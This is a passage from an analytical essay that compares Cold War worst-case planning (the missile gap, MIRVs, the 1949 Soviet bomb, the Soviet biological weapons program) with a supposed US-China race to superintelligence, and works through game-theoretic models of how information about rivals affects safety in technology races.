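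In October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly revealed that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear forces, but it is hard to say how this affected Soviet decisions. Belfield treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced that test four days before Gilpatric spoke. The speech may have had more influence on Khrushchev's decision to send medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. They could reach the United States from there, which partly made up for the Soviet shortage of intercontinental missiles, though Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

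By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, more than the United States. Some of this growth was probably a reaction to American superiority. But the September 1961 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along, and their urgent work on a second-generation missile began around 1958, before the United States had deployed many missiles. The Soviets would probably have built a substantial force anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

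### When a missile lead looked decisive

In the late 1950s, American strategists feared that a Soviet missile lead would open a short window for a disarming first strike, after which the United States couldn't retaliate. They would have disagreed with the argument, sometimes made by defenders of worst-case planning about AI, that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a mistake of a few hundred missiles hardly mattered.

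Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the popular belief that a few hydrogen bombs were enough to deter anyone. A critic had imagined the Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles and the United States with ten bombers, and thought a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers were at separate bases in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack was about one in a million. He warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at "critical junctures" in the 1960s.

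The fewer bases the bombers used, the greater the danger. A columnist had claimed there were at least 400 in the NATO countries alone, and Wohlstetter replied that this figure was more than ten times too high. Suppose all the bombers were on the ground at 40 bases and each missile had a 50% chance of destroying its target. With 160 missiles, close to the CIA's forecast, the Soviets could fire four at each base, and on average only two or three bases would survive. With 20 missiles, about 30 would survive. So an eightfold error in the estimate of Soviet missiles could change the answer to whether a country could still destroy its attacker.

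McNamara could tolerate such errors by 1967 because the United States had put bombers on alert, missiles in hardened silos, and other missiles on submarines that the Soviets couldn't find. His rule that about 400 delivered warheads were enough would be of little use to a country that didn't expect that many to survive a first strike.

The Gaither Report recommended much of what made the difference. It called for better radar, more dispersed aircraft, stronger shelters, and perhaps 500 bombers able to take off within the warning time available. These hedges would have been useful against 20 missiles as well as 200. The panel also wanted to raise the initial ICBM force from 80 to 600, which made much more sense if the missile gap was real. It estimated that its most important measures would cost $19 billion over five years, or roughly 10% of the defense budget each year, so the country could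 afford them even if the panel had overestimated the threat.

Strategists could draw quite different policies from the same fear. Wohlstetter thought trying to match Soviet missiles one for one was a mistake, since what mattered was how many weapons would survive an attack. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* cited him to support an "overwhelming" rather than marginal deterrent, which is close to the demand that America stay ahead in AI.

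Informed people in 1957 also thought a missile lead might be decisive, so the AI case is less unusual than it first seems. The Gaither panel wrote that year, "The next two years seem to us critical." The difference is that strategists then had a fairly good idea of how to make a Soviet lead less dangerous. Submarines that are harder to find would also help against some uses of AI, but nobody knows whether they would be enough against superintelligence.

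The episode also shows that a government with a large nuclear lead won't necessarily use it. The panel thought that an American surprise attack might almost completely disarm the Soviet bomber force, and by 1961 the Soviets had few ICBMs. White House staff studied a first strike during the Berlin crisis that year, but President Kennedy never ordered one. Even a very successful attack would have left Europe facing hundreds of medium-range missiles. China might still use an AI lead more aggressively than Kennedy used his nuclear one.

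### Soviet missile defenses and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defense system around Moscow. Some American analysts thought a second network, the Tallinn system, was also designed to stop missiles, which would have meant that the Soviets were starting to defend the whole country. If so, American missiles that survived a first strike might not reach their targets.

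The United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at different targets, a technology known as MIRV. Defenders would face far more warheads than they could intercept. The United States tested MIRV in 1968 and deployed it in 1970 on the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads.

The defenses turned out to be modest. The Tallinn system was for shooting down aircraft, and the Moscow system had 64 interceptors. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to 200 interceptors, a limit they later cut to 100. The treaty removed most of the original danger, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. By the mid-1970s its land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*.

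Fear of Soviet defenses was only one reason for MIRV. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that engineers had developed the idea to cover more targets with fewer missiles, then found that it also worked against defenses. So the United States might well have built MIRVs even if it had correctly understood the Tallinn system, though it would have been harder to explain why they were urgent.

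The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. Americans in the 1970s feared that this made their silos vulnerable, because MIRVs reduced the number of missiles needed to attack them. The United States had about 1,050 silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 2,100 single-warhead missiles, but only 210 missiles carrying ten warheads each.

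Some intelligence projections put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The Soviets declared about 6,600 in 1990. The number was lower partly because arms control agreements had limited how many warheads each missile could carry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* finds that the United States had also seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do. Even so, Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States first deployed MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can hit separate targets), said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had them.

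MIRVs are probably the clearest case of a rival copying a weapon that worst-case planning had helped to justify. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites interviews with former Soviet officials indicating that Moscow followed the American lead on MIRVs, as it did on many other technologies. Soviet engineers might eventually have developed them on their own, but American restraint could at least have allowed more time to negotiate a ban.

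### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 it estimated that the Soviets could have one by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. They tested one on August 29, 1949. The CIA repeated the same dates in a memorandum on September 20, three weeks after the test, because the analysts who wrote it didn't yet know that an Air Force plane had found evidence of the test in air samples over the Pacific.

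Worst-case planning protects a government only if its analysts have identified the worst case. These analysts had not, because they underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could obtain and how much the Soviets had learned from spies in the Manhattan Project. Even a planner who had assumed the earliest date in the July estimate would have been about ten months late.

The surprise Soviet atomic test in 1949 did the United States little immediate harm. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had one; a year later they had about 300 and five. One bomb couldn't disarm the United States, and the Soviets needed years to build enough bombs and bombers to threaten American cities. A first superintelligence might not need years to become dangerous, so the precedent is reassuring only if AI takeoff is slow.

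The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but this large lead in a revolutionary weapon did not give it a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. It had few bombs for most of that period, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading scientists had opposed a crash program, hoping that American restraint might set an example. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviets tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon the next year.

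Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. If Sakharov was right, Stalin was the worst-case planner that critics describe, and no American concession could have reassured him. But Truman would then have had good reason to expect a rival bomb.

### Biological weapons under the 1972 convention

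The best historical case for suspicion about a treaty is the Soviet biological weapons program. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. A British draft had included on-site verification, but the final text didn't. Cross (2021) writes that American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspections, and that the American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

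*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven of them were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if Moscow expected a major war.

The United States suspected cheating, especially after an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Defense Intelligence Agency later concluded that no peaceful purpose could justify the size of the Soviet effort. But Western governments didn't learn how large the program was until the director of one of its laboratories defected in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing. American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev as many as 15 times to close it. He knew about the program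 but repeatedly denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

A planner who assumed the worst about Soviet compliance would have been right from the first day. Yet years of cheating never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. Leitenberg found that the Soviets' delivery systems were sprayers and bomblets for medium-range aircraft, which couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for ICBMs. American submarines could still destroy Soviet cities, whatever diseases the Soviets developed.

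Soviet planners may have hoped for more. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff saw biological weapons as "potentially decisive" in some wars against the United States or China. After a nuclear exchange, for example, a disease that resisted common antibiotics might have prevented the surviving Americans from recovering, although the war would already have ruined the Soviet Union. His account of Soviet thinking is largely inference, because the relevant documents remain secret.

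Detection took more than 17 years, but under the earlier timing condition the delay wasn't fatal, because the program never came close to breakout. A secret AI project might reach a decisive lead in less than two years. The case is therefore strong evidence that a government can hide a huge violation of an uninspected treaty, but much weaker evidence that the victims are safe if they don't notice.

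The Soviet violation also didn't show that the United States should have kept its own biological weapons. Nixon had given them up before there was a treaty, partly because his government thought they had little military use. American security didn't depend on Soviet honesty in this case, so Washington could accept a weak agreement. Signing an equally weak agreement about superintelligence would be reckless.

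### What the Soviets believed about American compliance

Belfield treats the program as another mistaken race, in which the Soviets cheated at least partly because they expected the Americans to cheat. Some evidence supports this. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB regularly briefed them on a secret American program, which they had to match. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that his visit was superficial. A common Soviet explanation was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, so even empty military laboratories could be part of the deception.

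American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its program. Officials stopped the operation in mid-1971, a few months before the Soviet expansion. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that false American stories may have contributed to the Soviet effort, and that the Soviets appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

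Leitenberg, who wrote that book with Zilinskas, nevertheless told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, and Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American program could be. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services would have known that the United States had disarmed, even if they let others believe it hadn't.

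Other motives probably mattered more. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, in which Soviet science was far behind, and reportedly said that the party would pay for a weapon but not for ten drugs. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. Claims about American cheating helped both men, and without inspections, officials who doubted the claims had little evidence against them. The people doing the work seem to have had some sincere fear of America, while their superiors seem to have used the supposed threat to get what they already wanted.

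### Did the rival react?

Critics of worst-case planning argue that it provokes rivals into creating the danger it was meant to guard against. The record is mixed. Germany had abandoned its bomb program for its own reasons, so the Manhattan Project didn't provoke a German bomb, but it did speed up the Soviet one. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how Stalin turned a small wartime effort into a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. Moscow would surely have wanted a bomb eventually, but the Manhattan Project gave it a reason to hurry and, through espionage, a design to copy.

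The Soviets also followed the United States on MIRVs. Their missile buildup of the 1960s had some causes unrelated to American actions, and if Sakharov was right, they would have built the hydrogen bomb whatever Washington did. The biological weapons program is the hardest case for critics of worst-case planning, because Moscow expanded it just after the United States had shut down its own. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, said in 1979 that the Soviets built weapons both when the United States did and when it cut back.

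The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that people accept the idea of an action-reaction arms race mainly because few know the history. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) made a more specific objection in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, denying that American planners systematically overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. He had checked 51 public American forecasts of Soviet forces, mostly from the 1960s, and even the high end of each forecast's range reached the true figure in only nine.

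The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* likewise concludes that American analysts in the 1960s underestimated how much the Soviets would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. Their estimates were far too high in 1960 but soon became too low, perhaps because they overcorrected after the missile gap. Governments don't always exaggerate a threat, and a planner who discounted every warning would also have done badly.

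### How far a few cases can be trusted

These cases are not a random sample, because writers remember embarrassing errors like the missile gap and overlook the many estimates that were roughly right. A reader of Belfield's essay objected that it drew its lessons from two overestimates and mentioned underestimates only in passing. Belfield agreed that the essay couldn't show which mistake was more common, and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. That is a fair use of the cases, but it doesn't give officials a probability that there is a secret project in western China.

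We also can't know what would have happened without worst-case planning. A smaller American force might have made Moscow less fearful and prevented the Cuban missile crisis, or it might have led Khrushchev to take Berlin. Another reader pointed out that the fears of 1957 could easily have come true, since the Soviets were ahead in rockets and could have built many more missiles than they did.

The cases provide even less evidence about whether a hidden lead would be decisive. Only two, the Soviet bomb and the biological weapons program, involved a real danger that the United States had underestimated. Even if one in five such programs gave its owner a decisive advantage, there would be a 64% chance that neither of these two did, so the United States' survival is weak evidence that hidden leads are rarely decisive.

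The history is more useful for judging whether governments stop when they learn they were wrong, because that doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that there was no German bomb, the missile buildup continued after September 1961, and MIRV deployment continued after the treaty on missile defense. By then, each program had acquired other purposes and people whose careers depended on it. If Washington abandoned a restraint agreement because of the electricity report and later found only a commercial data center, it might have similar trouble ending the race. The cost $C$ of acting on a suspicion should therefore include the cost of a race that continues after the suspicion proves false.

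## How much can be known about a rival's progress and aims

American satellites could disprove the missile gap because a missile launcher is large and stays in one place. A secret AI project gives analysts much less to count. How much they can still learn matters because worst-case planning is easiest to defend when officials can't estimate probabilities. Suppose they can only place the chance of a Chinese breakout between 1% and 60%. If racing makes sense only above a suspicion threshold of 25%, that range doesn't tell them whether to race, and they may be tempted to plan for the worst regardless of probability. If better intelligence narrowed the range to between 5% and 10%, restraint would clearly be the better choice, and worst-case planning would lead them to race anyway.

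Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They also consider existing assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In a crisis, both might expect to win. But even if AI capabilities are hard to count, there can still be enough evidence for a useful estimate.

### What outsiders can see

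Training a frontier model takes many chips, a lot of electricity, large buildings and skilled researchers, and outsiders can track all of these to some extent. Trade records and company accounts give a rough count of advanced chips, though smuggling makes it less reliable. Satellites can photograph data centers and their cooling equipment. Analysts can follow researchers' publications and job changes, and may also learn something when the publications stop. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that American scientists began concealing their results on nuclear fission around 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the journals no longer carried this work and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

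Outsiders can also test any model a company releases. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American researchers can run it on their own computers.

Outsiders can't see a better training algorithm or an unreleased model. They also can't see how much of a laboratory's research its own AI systems already do, which might be the best sign of an approaching intelligence explosion.

Suppose the site in western China draws 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 chips if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including the equipment around it. If the chips match Nvidia's H100 and run at half speed for 100 days, they can perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 300 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The site could therefore easily violate such an agreement, but its chips could also be running existing models for paying customers.

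Even if analysts knew that the site housed a training run, they couldn't say how capable the new model would be. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a project with algorithms a year ahead of everyone else's would get as much from the site as others would from three times as many chips, and a project a year behind would get only a third as much. Even an exact measurement of the site's electricity use would therefore leave a ninefold range in effective computing power. Still, analysts could rule out a frontier training run in most buildings, because most draw no more power than a supermarket.

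### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model released in July matches an American one released in January, the lag is six months. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months is close to that average.

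After the September summit between Trump and Xi, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, VOA reported.

An average can hide large differences between skills. A country could be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking, and a military planner would care more about the hacking. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.

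The bigger problem for a worst-case planner is that these estimates cover only released models. Suppose the measured lag is six months. If American companies hold their models back for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is nine months. If the Americans hold theirs back for two months and the Chinese for six, the true lag is two months.

A lag in released models is even weaker evidence about a separate secret project, because Chinese companies might go on releasing models much as before if Beijing started one. Suppose a seven-month lag is 90% likely without a secret project and 80% likely with one. Observing that lag would lower the analysts' estimate of the chance of a secret project from 10% to only 9%.

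A very large project would make a steady lag less likely, because it would need many of the chips that Chinese companies use, and their public models should then fall further behind. If a seven-month lag were only 40% likely given such a project, observing that lag would lower the project's estimated probability to about 5%. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article, reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. That is better evidence against a crash program than any test score, though it can't rule out a smaller project with much better algorithms.

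### What China's leaders seem to want

A seven-month lag does not show whether a country is trying to get ahead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts a Chinese strategy built around long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger conclusion from his 2026 book chapter, where he wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

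Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, with three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article based on it. According to the article, China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems by spreading AI through many industries. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, China does say it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that is cautious wording for a country entering a race. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a goal to reach first.

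Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. But China's plans also tell thousands of officials and companies what to work on, so false plans would direct many of them to the wrong work. Funding also suggests that the plans are genuine. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

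In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The chief executives of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has a roadmap toward superintelligence. These companies might succeed even if Beijing never made AGI a national goal, and the government could then take over their work. An unremarkable Five-Year Plan is therefore not enough to reassure an American planner.

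Sacks emphasized that Beijing rejected a slowdown, but President Trump didn't want one either. The rejection is weaker evidence of Beijing's aims than it sounds, because a government would refuse to slow down if it were racing to superintelligence, and also if it regarded AI as the new electricity and saw no reason to ration it.

Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, so it hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

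As of 2026, China's leaders most likely want AI mainly for economic growth and national strength and are not organizing the country around superintelligence. That could change within a year or two, especially if they came to believe the American account of what the winner would gain. Washington would have some chance of noticing the change by watching for the Chinese government taking chips away from companies, leading researchers who stop publishing, or companies that suddenly stop releasing their best models.

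### Who gains from a larger threat

Many of the Americans who warn about China profit if Washington believes them. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive has given similar warnings, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer reports that the fund has more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

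Other companies have used the threat from China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

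Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, discusses critics who similarly object that the narrative overstates China's capabilities and serves commercial interests.

The warnings may still be true, as an arms manufacturer can be right about an enemy, but they should do little to change the view of an official who has no other evidence. Suppose a company would certainly warn of a secret Chinese project if there were one, but would give the same warning 90% of the time if there weren't. The warning should raise a 10% suspicion only to 11%. If an independent analyst would report a real project 80% of the time and a nonexistent one 10% of the time, the analyst's report should raise the same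 10% suspicion to 47%.

Some people also gain from making the threat look small. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls "misguided". People who want a slowdown for safety reasons can argue for it more easily if China isn't racing, and Beijing prefers to look harmless. Transformer's own position is less simple, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research center that, according to the article, appear to have helped shape the Biden administration's belief in a race to AGI.

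### When knowing a rival's capability is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, each team has a capability $x$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $x - s$, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - h$, where $h$ measures hostility, so at $h = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

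Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the follower, and losing is worth $(1-h)s$. The follower gives up if winning is worth no more than losing, so the leader can safely choose

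$$s = \frac{\Delta}{h}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it instead chooses $s = x/(1+h)$, again up to 1.

Information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the teams learn. Suppose that $h = 1$ and the leader has a capability of 1.2. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster. If both sides learn that the rival is at 1.0, the leader's advantage is only 0.2, so it cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. But if they learn that the rival is at 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

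To compare secrecy with openness, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the pairs of teams that might be racing. A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Hostility ($h$) | $\mu$ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
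| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't even know its own strength can't tell that it is weak and needs to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Governments and companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a method they expect to work are probably much less ignorant.

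The more practical choice is between secrecy and openness. At maximum hostility, openness is never safer than secrecy. At $h = 0.5$, openness is safer until $\mu$ reaches about 1.7, after which secrecy is safer. Under secrecy, a team gambles only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. Under openness, the danger arises when the teams are close in strength. A higher $\mu$ favors secrecy because the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

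### When luck decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. If the two sides have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a country wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1, 77% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 20.

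When $m$ is low, cutting corners gains a country very little, so both sides take more care. As $m$ falls, two countries that know they are close become careful faster than they would under secrecy. In the main example, with hostility at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when $m$ is below 6, and secrecy is safer above it. Even when secrecy is safer, the difference isn't necessarily large. In the extreme case where the higher score always wins, the same numbers give a danger of about 49% under either openness or secrecy.

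Emery-Xu and colleagues expect $m$ to be low in early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end of a race or when a technology improves on an existing one. In 2023 they treated predictions of imminent human-level AI as hype, since the experts they cited thought it was decades away. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If developers mostly need more chips and improvements to existing methods, $m$ is probably higher than it looked in 2023, and learning that the two countries are nearly level would be more dangerous. Worryingly, McGuire's description of China as close enough to believe it can catch up fits that case well.

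The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit the model loosely. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority. The launch made the Soviet achievement public, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December 1957 and succeeding the next month. South Africa hid its nuclear program, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race. But its neighbors could hardly have built nuclear weapons even if they had known, so secrecy may not be the reason there was no race.

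The danger of a large gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a follower that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a larger gap makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. A long American lead is therefore reassuring only if Chinese leaders don't regard losing as a catastrophe.

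These models also show how much harm a worst-case planner can do by assuming the shortest possible lead. Suppose $h$ is 1 and the United States is ahead by 0.6. If both countries know this, the United States chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If American planners assume a lead of only 0.1, they cut safety to 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster to 90%, even though nobody is close behind them. They also have good reason to worry about underestimating China. If the real lead is 0.1 and they believe it is 0.6, China can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5.

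### Learning about compliance and caution

Both models describe countries that are already racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information could have a different effect if agreements were possible, because each country could make its restraint depend on what the other did. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

Washington could learn whether China was keeping an agreement without learning exactly how good its best model was. Inspectors could verify a limit on training runs, and detect a breakout sooner, by counting chips and checking how their owners used them. They would not need to copy algorithms or publish test scores. If the two countries were nearly level, this limited inspection might be safer than full disclosure.

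A government would also benefit from knowing how seriously its rival takes the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy takes less care when it races against an autocracy that is less worried about a disaster, because it expects the autocracy to neglect safety. They suggest the same could happen if a country merely believes that its rival considers the race decisive. An American government that wrongly thinks Beijing is indifferent to losing control of AI would then make its own systems less safe.

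The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could correct some mistakes of this kind. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first goal for the dialogue was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Reports of real accidents would be harder to dismiss than talk alone, which is easy to fake. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since Washington can't tell Beijing about an accident that an American laboratory hasn't reported.
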